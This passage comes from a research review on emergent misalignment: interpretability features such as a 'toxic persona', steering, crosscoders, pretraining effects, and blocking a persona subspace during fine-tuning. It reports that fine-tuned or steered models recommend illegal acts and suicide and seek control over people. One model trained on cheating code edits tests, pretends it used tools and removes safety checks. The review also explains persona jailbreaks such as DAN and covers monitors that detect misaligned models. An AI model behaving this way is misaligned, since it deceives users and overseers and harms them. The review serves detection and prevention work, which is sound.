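The features also produce different kinds of misbehaviour. Steering GPT-4o with #10 makes it recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while steering with #31 causes factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice tended to have high activation of #31 and #55, while #249 was more active in models trained on subtly wrong advice. The first group also gave more absurd or satirical answers. No fine-tuned model had the same mix of misbehaviour as any single feature, so fine-tuning seems to change several features at once, in proportions that depend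 on the training data.

### The toxic persona

Feature #10 had the strongest effect on misalignment. In web text, it activates most on quotations from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's published examples include German airmen laughing about firing on a crowd in a market square, and a fan-fiction character plotting to force someone into marriage. The feature seems to track the speaker across a whole passage.

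In chat data, #10 activates most on passages that users had flagged as offensive and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chat model break its rules. In persona jailbreaks, the user asks the model to play a character without rules, such as DAN ("Do Anything Now"). In others, the user disguises a harmful request as, say, historical research. Wang's team compared the feature's peak activation on 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary instructions. A random persona jailbreak activated #10 more than a random ordinary instruction 96% of the time, and more than a random jailbreak of another kind 93% of the time. The feature therefore responds more to the character in a prompt than to the attempt to break rules.

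Steering with feature #10 makes GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain. When offered a wish, the steered model asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Steering strongly enough to cause misalignment also sometimes made its answers incoherent or cut them short. Subtracting the feature almost completely removed misalignment from the model trained on insecure code, but left some in the model trained on bad legal advice, so something besides #10 must contribute to the second model's behaviour.

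These results establish two of the claims about prior presence. The direction is readable in the base model, because the sparse autoencoder was trained on that model's activations on ordinary documents, and steering along it changes the post-trained model's behaviour. The results do not show that harmful fine-tuning can change behaviour only through this direction.

### Detecting misaligned models

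Among the models Wang's team compared, the increase in feature #10 perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The feature's average activation on a single evaluation question was enough to classify a model accurately, although unrelated questions worked less well. This result is partly expected, because the team found the feature by looking for large increases in many of the same misaligned models. Models that weren't used to select the feature provide a fairer test.

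Some of these models were trained on mixtures of good and bad examples, with 6,000 examples in each mixture. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the examples were bad for subtly wrong health advice, and at 75% for insecure code. But feature #10 was already substantially more active at 5%, or 300 bad examples, when none of the sampled answers were misaligned. The feature can therefore reveal an effect of bad data that the evaluation questions miss. The result doesn't show how early in a single training run the feature would give a warning, because each mixture was used to train a separate model.

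The team also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that involved cheating, such as changing the tests meant to check the code. This model gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions, but #10 was more active in it than in a control model trained on honest solutions. Other tests revealed misbehaviour that the 44 questions had missed. The cheating model was more likely to pretend that it had used a tool it couldn't access, and to remove safety checks that got in its way. #10 may not have caused all of this behaviour, since steering with it didn't make the model pretend about tools more often, while steering with a separate deception feature did.

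Training GPT-4o on human-written answers, even harmless ones, made it give some misaligned answers and many incoherent ones, but feature #10 was not very active. Wang's team thinks the resulting models were producing garbled text, some of which happened to read as malicious, rather than adopting a malicious character. A monitor based on #10 would probably miss this kind of misbehaviour.

The team then briefly trained the insecure-code model on correct health advice, which reduced its misalignment rate on the 44 questions to 0.5%. The activation of feature #10 also fell, but it stayed above its original level. This could mean that some of the change survives and might reappear under other prompts, or that a slightly raised activation is harmless.

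All of these measurements require a model that has already been fine-tuned. But feature #10 can also help score data before fine-tuning, because steering the original model with it lowers that model's loss on wrong advice.

### Models never trained to refuse

The erosion of safety training can't fully explain emergent misalignment, because a model that wasn't trained to refuse requests can also become misaligned. Wang's team fine-tuned a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o on wrong advice, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary GPT-4o did. OpenAI had made the helpful-only version by removing refusals from its post-training data and then rewarding it for answering every request.

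However, 7% of the helpful-only model's answers were already misaligned before any further training. In about half of these, it recommended suicide to a user who had asked for help with an ordinary problem. The team suspects this was a side effect of training the model to comply with every request. Fine-tuning on harmless human-written data increased its misalignment rate up to threefold, but mostly in the areas where it already misbehaved. Only the synthetic wrong answers and insecure code produced the broad pattern of misalignment seen in ordinary GPT-4o.

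The experiment also doesn't show whether the relevant representations formed in pretraining or in the rest of post-training, because the helpful-only model had already learned to act as an assistant. The evidence for pretraining is that the sparse autoencoder's features came from the base model.

### The argument from reinforcement learning

Wang's team also found broad misalignment after training o3-mini by reinforcement learning. The prompts in each run came from one of four fields, and a grader model rewarded inaccurate answers or, for code, insecure ones. The team took the result as a hint that the model already represented broad misalignment before this training. They assumed that a single score per answer carries too little information to build a complicated new behaviour, so the reward probably selected something already in the model.

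That assumption is weaker than it looks. Suppose the grader only passed or failed each answer. One answer to each of the 6,000 training prompts would then supply up to 6,000 bits. Selecting one feature from a dictionary of 2.1 million takes only

log₂(2,100,000) ≈ 21 bits.

The reward therefore carries much more information than is needed to select a single feature, so counting bits can't rule out that training built something more complex.

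A better reason to expect reuse is that reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model writes, so it can't strengthen a kind of answer the model never produces. This could explain why the helpful-only version of o3-mini became considerably more misaligned than the safety-trained version, even though both started at 0% on the evaluation. There was no such gap between helpful-only and safety-trained versions of GPT-4o under supervised training, where the bad answers are supplied. But this reasoning only suggests that the model could already produce the behaviour, not that a particular direction already existed in its activations.

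The grader may also have unintentionally rewarded malice directly within the narrow field. Malicious advice is often wrong, so a grader meant to reward inaccuracy might score it higher than an honest mistake. If so, only the spread of malice to other topics would need explaining.

Training the safety-trained o3-mini to give wrong health advice failed, and the model neither earned high rewards nor became misaligned. In the other runs that rewarded bad answers, misalignment and incoherence increased together, so the team reported the last checkpoint at which the model was still reasonably coherent.

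o3-mini's reasoning gives some independent support for recruitment. Before training on bad rewards, it often included reminders that the model was ChatGPT. Afterwards, it sometimes referred to "AntiGPT", DAN or a "bad boy persona" instead. AntiGPT and DAN are familiar jailbreak characters, so the model had presumably learned about them before this training. However, naming a character could be a result of the changed behaviour rather than its cause. To test recruitment directly, researchers would need to measure features like #10 in the model after reinforcement learning, then repeat the training with those directions blocked.

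### Features that fall during fine-tuning

The original ranking included only features whose activation rose. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported on the 1,000 features whose activation fell the most. The method was the same, except that the main test was whether adding a weakened feature back would realign the misaligned models.

Adding back many of these features reduced misalignment. Of the ten that worked best, two mark answers in question-and-answer text and four relate to giving advice, such as planning advice or support from a peer. Another, #−1, was the feature whose activation fell the most overall. Adding it back reduced the misalignment rate to below 1% in every misaligned model, and fewer than 1% of answers were incoherent. The other realigning features all made the answers less coherent.

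In web documents, #−1 activates on explanatory and instructional writing. In chats, it activates most on the last token of the marker that opens each assistant message, where it is also the most active feature in the dictionary. When OpenAI steered the model against it, GPT-5 described the resulting answers as "creative, abstract, and whimsical". Steering towards it produced clear, neutral and practical advice. The post concludes that #−1 represents the assistant persona.

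This feature is good evidence that post-training reuses directions from the base model. The base model already used the direction for a type of writing, and the chat model uses it at the point where the assistant's reply begins. This fits the finding by Lu and colleagues that the Assistant Axis draws on helpful human characters already present in base models.

Many of the helpful-assistant features that realigned a misaligned model when added caused little misalignment when subtracted from the original model. In contrast, adding the toxic and sarcastic features misaligned the original model, and subtracting them realigned the misaligned one. OpenAI therefore describes the toxic features as drivers of misalignment and the assistant features as protection against it.

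A simpler explanation for part of this asymmetry is that a strong push towards a calm, instructional tone might suppress malicious answers whatever their cause, as an instruction to write like a manual would. Successful realignment then wouldn't show that losing the feature had caused the misalignment. Removing the feature from an aligned model tests this more directly, and for many of the protective features, removal had only a small effect. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found the same combination of stronger jailbreak features and weaker assistant features across four open models.

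### Ranking features by their effect on an answer

Ranking features by change in activation can miss a feature that changed little but had a large effect on the behaviour. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) tried to rank features by their influence on particular answers. They sampled 35 pairs of answers from a model fine-tuned on wrong health information. Both answers in a pair came from the same prompt, but only one was misaligned.

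For each feature, they estimated how much less likely an answer would become if the activation along the feature's direction *d* were at its usual level. If *h* is the activation, *h̄* is the average activation over many prompts, and *g* is the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to *h*, the estimate is

attribution = −(*g* · *d*) × ((*h* − *h̄*) · *d*).

The first factor measures how sensitive the answer is to the direction, and the second measures how far the activation is from average. If *g* · *d* is −0.2 and the activation is 3 above average along *d*, the attribution is 0.6. A feature at its average level gets an attribution of zero, even if steering it would have a large effect. For each pair, the researchers subtracted the aligned answer's attribution from the misaligned answer's, then averaged the differences over all pairs.

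The top 100 features by this measure included more that could steer misalignment than the top 100 by change in activation. The strongest was a "provocative" feature that activates on heated political argument. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53%. It also ranked first in a second experiment, on a model that endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have.

The method needs only one model, so it doesn't require a comparison before and after fine-tuning. It also shows that the choice of ranking affects which features look important. The toxic persona is the best steering feature among those Wang's team tested, but better ones may exist outside the 1,000 candidates.

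### Replication in Llama and Qwen

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, partially replicated the GPT-4o results in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained sparse autoencoders with 131,072 features on both models before any harmful fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice and recorded how the average activation changed at the last token before the answer.

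Next, they computed the cosine similarity between this change and each feature's direction, and examined the 200 most similar features. They chose ten of these per model by hand, using steering tests and descriptions written by Claude. In Llama, one feature activates on DAN prompts in which the user asks the model to be evil, and another on emotional manipulation and coercive relationships. The Qwen features include two for sarcasm, one for fictional villains such as Sauron and one for cruelty. When steered with the cruelty feature, Qwen claimed to enjoy making people suffer.

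Removing the ten features at a single layer significantly reduced the misalignment rate on Betley's eight questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but did not eliminate it. The models stayed coherent. The features were also fairly stable across training runs. When Arditi and Chen repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds, all ten Llama features were in the top 200 each time. Five of the Qwen features were in the top 200 in all three runs, and nine were in at least two.

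The similarities are small, from 0.079 to 0.134 in Llama. If the ten directions were perpendicular, they would account for about 11% of the squared length of the change. Some similarity would also arise by chance in such a large dictionary, since the best match among 131,072 random directions would reach roughly 0.07. The steering and removal tests are therefore much better evidence than the similarities.

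Training on good medical advice also strengthened the ten features, though less than bad advice did. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* calls this surprising and tentatively suggests that chat training suppresses these features so heavily that any further fine-tuning partly reverses the suppression. If so, an increase in a villain feature would not by itself indicate bad data, and a monitor would need to compare it with the increase after harmless training.

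The replication supports a narrower claim than the GPT-4o study does about whether the features existed before fine-tuning. Its dictionaries describe instruction-tuned models, so the features could have come from post-training. About 0.5% of the dictionaries' training text also consisted of misaligned examples. These can't have added directions to the model, because its weights stayed fixed, but they may have led the dictionary to form separate features for malicious answers. In a comparison of four Llama dictionaries, the one trained only on pretraining text yielded noticeably fewer relevant features than those whose training text included chats, even when it included no misaligned examples. Wang's team did find persona features using only pretraining text, but with a dictionary 16 times as large and more than 200 times as much data.

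### The blind spot of a dictionary trained beforehand

A sparse autoencoder trained before the harmful fine-tuning can only show which of its existing features changed, and it may represent a new direction as a mixture of old ones.

Suppose the residual stream has three numbers and the dictionary has two features, toxicity along (1, 0, 0) and sarcasm along (0, 1, 0). Fine-tuning creates a new direction, (0.48, 0.36, 0.8), and moves activations 5 units along it. The change is

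5 × (0.48, 0.36, 0.8) = (2.4, 1.8, 4).

Model diffing would show that toxicity rose by 2.4 and sarcasm by 1.8. The remaining component, of length 4, would be counted as reconstruction error, even though it makes up 64% of the squared length of the change. Subtracting the toxicity feature might still reduce the bad behaviour, because the new direction overlaps with that feature. The researchers would then have found two old features that seemed to have strengthened, at least one of which had a causal effect, but they would have missed the new direction.

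Steering the original GPT-4o with #10 can make it misaligned, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A direction present before fine-tuning is therefore enough to produce the behaviour, but the fine-tuned models may produce it through a new direction that only resembles #10. Comparing the dictionary's reconstruction error on the same text before and after fine-tuning would be a partial check. A large increase would suggest that something new had appeared, although a small new direction with a large effect on behaviour could still go unnoticed.

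### Dictionaries trained on both models

A crosscoder trains one dictionary on both models together. For activations *a* from the original model and *b* from the fine-tuned one, it finds a single set of feature strengths *z*ᵢ and makes two reconstructions:

*â* = Σᵢ *z*ᵢ*p*ᵢ and *b̂* = Σᵢ *z*ᵢ*q*ᵢ.

Each feature therefore has two directions, *p*ᵢ in the original and *q*ᵢ in the fine-tuned model. Their relative length is

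*R*ᵢ = ‖*q*ᵢ‖ / (‖*p*ᵢ‖ + ‖*q*ᵢ‖).

A feature with a value near 0.5 is about equally strong in both models, while one with a value near 1 belongs almost entirely to the fine-tuned model. A crosscoder could in principle reveal new features that an earlier dictionary misses.

A crosscoder can make existing features look new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) traces many of these errors to a common way of penalising active features during the crosscoder's training. A different method, which keeps only the largest feature strengths in each batch, was much less prone to them. It still found features specific to the chat model, including some related to refusal and to detecting false information. Post-training may therefore create some features rather than only recruit existing ones.

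Brief, narrow fine-tuning poses the opposite problem. The changes are rare and small, so the crosscoder can reconstruct nearly everything with shared features and ignore them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) addresses this by reserving separate parts of the dictionary for features exclusive to each model. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserved 80% of the dictionary for differences and added a second loss,

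*L*_Δ = ‖(*b* − *a*) − Σᵢ *z*ᵢ(*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)‖²,

where the sum covers only the reserved features. This rewards the dictionary for explaining what changed, even when the change is small. As a check, they applied the method to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. No value of *R* rose above 0.506, and none of the features passed the steering tests.

Kassem and colleagues then compared Llama and Qwen models before and after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. The method found two main features, one that increased misaligned answers and one that made the models refuse even harmless requests. Adding the first feature to the original models also made them misaligned, so they conclude that it represents an ability the models already had but didn't normally use.

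Another of their experiments shows why that conclusion needs more evidence. They studied a Llama model fine-tuned on invented documents containing false baking advice. The original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes, but it agreed when steered with the recovered feature. It presumably knew about ovens and cakes before steering, but it didn't hold this false belief. A direction found with the help of a fine-tuned model can therefore add content that the original model lacked.

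Many features also pointed in quite different directions in the two models, with a cosine similarity of typically only about 0.2 between a feature's two directions. Length alone doesn't capture this difference. In a test without the fine-tuning data, the most extreme feature had an *R* of about 0.525, so its direction was only about 11% longer in the fine-tuned model, which by length alone looks like a slightly strengthened old feature. To show that a feature existed before fine-tuning, researchers would need to check that *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are similar in both direction and length, and that *p*ᵢ alone steers the original model.

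## Whether pretraining text explains these features

A feature that existed before harmful fine-tuning strengthened it must have come from an earlier stage of training. Vetter and colleagues used instruction-tuned models, so some of the features could have come from post-training, and their claim that such features "must originate from pre-training" is too strong. Pretraining is still the obvious place to look, since its text includes descriptions of villains, swindlers and satirists. The team identified features that cause misalignment, searched for web pages that activate them, and then fine-tuned models on those pages.

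### Features that cause misalignment on their own

The models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Vetter's team fine-tuned one copy of each on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers and another on good answers from the same field. Over 44 test prompts, they ranked features by how much more active each was in the copy trained on harmful answers than in the copy trained on good ones. This comparison was meant to leave out changes that any training in the field would cause.

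Most of the 200 features that rose the most were unrelated to alignment. The team therefore read descriptions of the features, picked 25 to 39 candidates per model by hand, and steered aligned models with each one. As in Wang's study, they allowed at most 10% of answers to be incoherent. About a fifth of the candidates caused misalignment.

The strongest feature was one in Gemma 3 that activates on requests to adopt an uncensored or evil persona. Steering with it made 62% of all answers to Betley's eight questions misaligned, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, while harmful fine-tuning of any of the four models gave at most 35%. The steered model's answers described it as a harmful assistant and contained cruel plans, much like those of GPT-4o steered with its toxic persona feature. The strongest feature in Gemma 2 also produced more misaligned answers than fine-tuning did. In Llama and Qwen,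 the strongest features reached 25% and 16%, compared with 27% for the most misaligned fine-tune of each.

The 62% is the best result from many combinations of feature and strength. The team chose among them with the same eight questions, so new questions would probably give a lower figure. But not every feature has this effect when steered strongly. In three of the models, the team steered with 50 features drawn at random from the same 200. The random features' best misalignment rates averaged between 0.06% and 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the hand-picked ones. The team didn't report this control for Gemma 3, which produced the 62%.

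The size of a feature's change during fine-tuning did not predict its steering effect. In Gemma 2, a feature for sarcastic praise had the fourth or fifth largest increase in all three fields, but steering with it produced misaligned answers only 10% of the time. A feature for megalomaniac declarations ranked between 74th and 330th, and steering with it produced them more than 35% of the time. Ranking features by change can therefore help find candidates, but it does not measure each feature's effect on behaviour.

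The amount of misalignment a feature caused when added also did not predict how much subtracting it would remove. Adding Gemma 2's feature for moralising about gender roles made 35% of answers misaligned. Subtracting it from the model trained on bad legal advice lowered the rate only from 16.7% to 14.6%, while subtracting the megalomania feature lowered it to 0.4%. Some features can evidently produce misalignment without contributing much to the misalignment that fine-tuning causes.

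### Which web pages activate the features

To see what kind of text activates the features, Vetter's team took one million web pages, spread evenly over 24 topics, from Dolma 3, the open corpus used to pretrain Olmo 3. They ranked the pages separately for each of 23 features that had caused misalignment. A page's score was the feature's average activation over all the page's tokens, so that a single strongly activating word couldn't put a page at the top.

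Many of the top pages described villains, often on fan sites or in role-play. Others dealt with domination, including first-person accounts of abuse and reports of vigilantes who presented their violence as self-defence. The top pages for the sarcasm and jailbreak features covered many subjects, but shared a mocking tone or explained how to get around a restriction. For some of these features, no topic made up more than 10% of the top 1,000 pages. Blogs and political opinion pieces were common throughout.

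The features also respond to harmless text, such as sarcastic film reviews and abuse survivors' accounts that condemn the behaviour they describe. If models learn the features from such text, a filter for dangerous material would miss much of it.

To check the ranking, the team fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 top-ranked pages for one of its features. The feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases, and in eight of those its increase was among the 200 largest. The ranking therefore finds text that pushes a model in the expected direction. But these models did not become coherently misaligned, so strengthening a persona feature is not enough to change the assistant's behaviour.

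### Fine-tuning on the pages and on machine-written versions

One reason for the failure could be that a raw web page doesn't look like an assistant's answer. The team therefore prepared the pages for three features more carefully. They started from the top 50,000 pages for each, had language models score them for quality and for harmful attitudes, and had Llama write a question that each page might answer. They kept the best 1,000 pairs and made two datasets from them:

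- In the tidied version, GPT-4o-mini removed menus, adverts and other web clutter but kept the human author's content and tone.
- In the synthetic version, GPT-4o-mini used the page only as inspiration and wrote a new question and answer, with instructions not to soften the content or add warnings.

They also made both versions from random pages. These are the results for the two Gemma models with 1,000 training examples at the same learning rate, with the share of incoherent answers in brackets:

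| Training data | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved pages, tidied | 2.3% (73.3%) | 4.6% (32.1%) |
| Random pages, tidied | 3.8% (66.3%) | 1.7% (37.1%) |
| Synthetic pairs from retrieved pages | 6.3% (16.3%) | 10.4% (9.6%) |
| Synthetic pairs from random pages | 3.8% (9.2%) | 4.0% (8.8%) |

Training on the human-written pages mostly made the models incoherent, and in Gemma 2 the villainous pages did no more harm than random ones. Lower learning rates reduced the incoherence but also the misalignment. The synthetic pairs caused mostly coherent misalignment, and this held across models. Gemma 2 reached 10.8% misalignment when trained on pairs made from pages retrieved with Gemma 3's jailbreak feature, well below the 17% to 35% that the original bad advice produced.

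Vetter and colleagues conclude that the content of the pages accounts for most of the effect. The figures above support this for Gemma 3, where random pages account for 4.0 of the 10.4 points. In Gemma 2 they account for 3.8 of the 6.3 points, so content accounts for only about 40%. Pooled over both models and two learning rates, 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on pairs from retrieved pages, compared with 2.3% after training on pairs from random pages. Only one of the four individual comparisons was statistically significant. Each comparison used one training run per dataset, and the answers came from eight questions.

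The retrieved pages had also passed a filter that favoured harmful attitudes, while the random ones apparently hadn't, since the team used all 1,100 it sampled for training or evaluation. Some of the difference may therefore come from the filter rather than the persona feature. Random pages that had passed the same filter would be a better control.

### An existing persona or machine-written phrasing

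Vetter's team suggest that fine-tuning may bind a persona "formed in pre-training to the assistant role" rather than teach a new one. On this reading, an attitude expressed in a blog post doesn't carry over to the assistant because the author is plainly a blogger, and nothing links that person to the model. A direct reply to a user's question comes from the assistant, so the same attitude becomes attached to the assistant. The synthetic pairs would then be an efficient way to select a persona the model has already learned.

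A rival explanation is that machine-written text is effective because of its phrasing. The model may learn too much else from human text at the same time. The loss in supervised fine-tuning is the sum of −log *p* over the tokens of an answer. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, and ten of them express malice, with a probability of 0.05 each. Those ten add 10 × 3.0 = 30 to the loss. If a blogger wrote the other 90 in a style that is unlikely under the model, with a probability of 0.2 each, they add 90 × 1.61 ≈ 145. In a machine-written answer, the other 90 tokens might have a probability of 0.8 each and add only 20. The malicious tokens would then account for 17% of the loss for the blog post and 60% for the machine-written answer.

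These probabilities are invented, but they would explain why the web pages mainly damaged coherence. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on human-written answers, it began to become incoherent within five to ten steps.

The tidied pages show that putting a question before a human text isn't enough, but they don't separate the two explanations, because a blog post with a question added later still doesn't read like a reply. Li and colleagues provide some evidence that format matters even without a switch from human to machine text. In Qwen2.5-32B, they compared the misalignment directions that different fine-tunes produced. The direction from bad medical advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 to the one from unpopular aesthetic preferences, a dataset that differs in content but has the same conversational form. Its similarity to the direction from the same medical advice rewritten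 as code was only 0.46.

Researchers could test these explanations by training a model on harmful replies to users' questions, written by people in the assistant's usual format. If the model became coherently misaligned, machine phrasing would not be necessary for the effect. Vetter and colleagues propose a similar experiment, and they know of no case in which supervised fine-tuning on human-written data has caused emergent misalignment.

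### Changing how pretraining text portrays AI

The link between the features and the retrieved pages is only a correlation. A page that activates a feature shows what the feature responds to, but the model may have learned the feature from other text. For example, a model trained on text with villains only in novels would probably still respond to a fan page about one. The four models' developers haven't published their pretraining data, so Dolma 3 is a stand-in, and nobody else can tell whether the models were trained on these pages. To show that such pages create the features, the team would have had to remove them from pretraining or add more, which it couldn't afford.

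Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed how pretraining text portrays AI, though not how it portrays villains in general. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. They used ordinary text for one model and, for another, text from which a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining data. For the other two, they used ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI system faces a dilemma. The AI behaves badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

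The test questions tell the model that it is an AI and offer it an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, it can design its successor to adopt the developers' goals or its own. The synthetic documents covered scenarios like those in 2,671 questions drawn from articles and podcasts. The team wrote no documents for another 1,503 questions drawn from a textbook. The base models chose the misaligned action this often:

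| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which extended to questions they didn't cover and persisted after post-training. When a system prompt asked for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the post-trained model that had been trained on these documents chose the misaligned action on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Limited resources allowed the team only one training run per condition. The test also measures which of two written options a model picks, not what it would do in a real task.

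Tice's team then used LoRA to fine-tune all four post-trained models separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. All four became misaligned each time. The misalignment rates on Betley's eight questions varied, but no kind of pretraining gave consistently lower rates. After the financial fine-tune, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

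One likely reason is that all four models were trained on plenty of text about malicious people. The filter removed documents that named an AI company or a fictional machine such as HAL 9000, or that combined a word like "robot" with one like "manipulates". It would have kept a novel about a human swindler. If harmful fine-tuning draws on characters like those in Vetter's retrieved pages, Tice's changes left those characters in the training data.

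The persona selection model suggests another reason why a large difference in starting behaviour could disappear during fine-tuning. If the multiple-choice rates of 45% and 9% are used as the weights that two of the base models initially give to a misaligned Assistant, the odds are 0.45/0.55 ≈ 0.82 and 0.09/0.91 ≈ 0.10, which differ by a factor of about 8. If each harmful training example doubled the odds, three more examples would cancel the difference, and each of the three datasets contains thousands. Multiple-choice rates are a crude substitute for these weights, so the calculation is only illustrative.

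### A synthetic language with two kinds of answer

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) controlled the pretraining data much more closely by inventing a language. A prompt in this language is a chain of three to six items. Each item has its own small grammar, so it can appear as several strings of tokens, much as people can phrase one idea in several ways. A domain determines which items can follow each other, and a task determines which items belong in the answer.

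Every task has two valid answers. In an easy task, these are the last and first items in the chain. In a hard task, the items fall into two hidden categories, and each answer lists all the items in one category. The team arbitrarily labels one kind of answer "aligned" and the other "misaligned".

Researchers pretrained small GPT-2 models from scratch and trained them to give only aligned answers. They then fine-tuned the models very briefly on misaligned answers for one of 96 combinations of task and domain, which let them count how often misaligned answers appeared in the other 95.

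Across models, the share of misaligned answers in the pretraining data ranged from 32.5% to 100%. After fine-tuning on the easy task, 15% to 18% of answers outside that task were misaligned, regardless of the share in pretraining. After fine-tuning on the hard task, this rate rose from about 7% to about 15% as the share in pretraining increased.

Misalignment outside the trained combination was 7% at the lowest pretraining share and 15% at the highest, or 0.20 and 0.37 times the rate within it. The rates within the trained combination were therefore about 35% and 41%, so the fine-tuning worked about equally well in these models. More exposure in pretraining mainly made the misalignment spread further.

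Misaligned answers that the alignment training failed to remove seem unlikely to explain these counts, even though more exposure might leave more of them behind. The team started from the same aligned models for both tasks, so leftover answers should have raised the figures for the easy task too, but those stayed flat. A more serious limit is that the study compares only one easy and one hard task. Askin and colleagues also leave open whether the result holds in natural language.

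### How both results can hold

In Askin's hard task, misalignment spread further when the model had more often seen the kind of answer that fine-tuning later taught. Tice's changes to pretraining gave no consistent protection against harmful fine-tuning. These findings are compatible, partly because the two teams varied different things. Askin's team varied exposure to those answers by a factor of three, while Tice's team varied how often text showed AI systems behaving well or badly and did not change the bad advice given by humans.

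The easy task may also be the better comparison for Tice's models. In that task, misalignment spread as far at the lowest level of exposure as at any higher level. A model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text has been exposed to a great deal of bad advice and malice, so it too may be past the point where the amount affects how far misalignment spreads. This is a guess, since nobody has measured where that point lies for natural language.

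Neither study tests the most informative case, a model pretrained on almost no text about malicious people. Askin's lowest share was 32.5%, so every model had been trained on the misaligned answers before fine-tuning. Pretraining a natural-language model without such text would require a filter for human cruelty and deceit as strict as Tice's filter for AI. That filter might have unwanted effects, since Tice and colleagues cite evidence that models need some toxic text in pretraining to learn what to avoid.

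### Documents that explain the harmful data

Text a model is trained on before post-training can reduce the spread of misalignment if it gives the model another explanation for the harmful examples. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter base model. They then trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents describing a "quarantine" mode, which the new token marks. In these documents, AI systems misbehave in quarantine mode for research purposes and behave well everywhere else.

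After teaching the model to chat, the team fine-tuned it on the medical, financial and sports data with a system prompt that placed it in quarantine mode, then tested it without that prompt. Its misalignment rate averaged 17% over six tests of broad misalignment, compared with 41% for a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but never trained on the documents about quarantine mode. The documents, rather than the wording of the prompt, therefore caused the reduction. This resembles the educational control in Betley's experiment.

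The benefit did not appear reliably in models of 30 and 550 billion parameters from the same family. Prompts that resembled the quarantine prompt also brought back some misalignment, even without the special token. O'Brien and colleagues found that a simpler method, which needs no extra documents, reduced broad misalignment about as well and narrow misalignment more. During the harmful fine-tuning, they used a system prompt that told the model to give dangerous advice.

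## Whether harmful fine-tuning uses the existing directions

Language models contain directions for malicious characters before any harmful fine-tuning, and adding these directions makes the models misbehave. But a model could have a usable direction for malice and still become misaligned in some other way. Researchers have proposed three main alternatives to recruitment:

- Fine-tuning erodes the model's safety training, so the model drifts back towards an earlier, less aligned state.
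- Misalignment is a by-product of the weight changes that help with the narrow task, and didn't exist as a unit beforehand.
- Fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart, which *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* calls persona-model collapse.

If fine-tuning uses an existing direction, blocking that direction during training should prevent misalignment, and adding it to the original model should produce misalignment. If misalignment comes from the erosion of safety training, a harmless fine-tune that undoes as much post-training as a harmful one should cause as much misalignment, and a base model, which has no safety training to lose, should be hard to misalign. If misalignment is a by-product, we have no reason to expect one direction chosen in advance to be essential, or unrelated datasets to converge on the same one. If it comes from a collapse,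 the model should behave erratically, in ways that don't match any particular character. More than one of these explanations could be partly right.

### Blocking a subspace during fine-tuning

Nadaf directly tested whether harmful fine-tuning uses existing directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before training any harmful model, Nadaf used contrastive teacher forcing to extract a persona subspace and saved it. The subspace had up to four dimensions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on risky financial advice while projecting this subspace out of the residual stream, and switched the projection off before testing.

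Each model answered 83 questions, including Betley's eight, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged the answers. The misalignment rate is the share of all answers, averaged over questions, that were misaligned, coherent and not about the training topic. The last column gives the share of answers to financial questions that scored below 50 for alignment, which shows whether the model learned the narrow task.

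| Treatment during fine-tuning | Misalignment rate | Bad answers to financial questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 90.2% |
| Persona subspace projected out | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random subspace projected out | 27.5% | 89.4% |

The share of the misalignment that passes through the persona subspace is 100% (1 − 0/27.7 = 1), compared with less than 1% for the random subspace. The blocked model's answers were also more coherent than those of the ordinary fine-tune, so gibberish doesn't explain the absence of misalignment.

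The projection also worked when Nadaf trained on extreme sports data instead, reducing the rate from 25.9% to 0.0%. The effect lasted through a second pass over the financial data, after which the rate was 25.3% without the projection and 0.02% with it. In contrast, misalignment returned in the second pass in work Nadaf cites by Ustaomeroglu and Qu, who penalised misalignment features during training instead of removing them.

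These results count against the by-product explanation. Fine-tuning could still produce side effects in more than 5,100 dimensions at each layer, but none of them made the model misaligned.

### What else the projection removed

The blocked model never learned to give reckless financial advice, so the experiment doesn't show that broad misalignment can be separated from the narrow task. Nadaf had required in advance that its score on that task stay within five percentage points of the ordinary fine-tune's, but it was 90 points lower.

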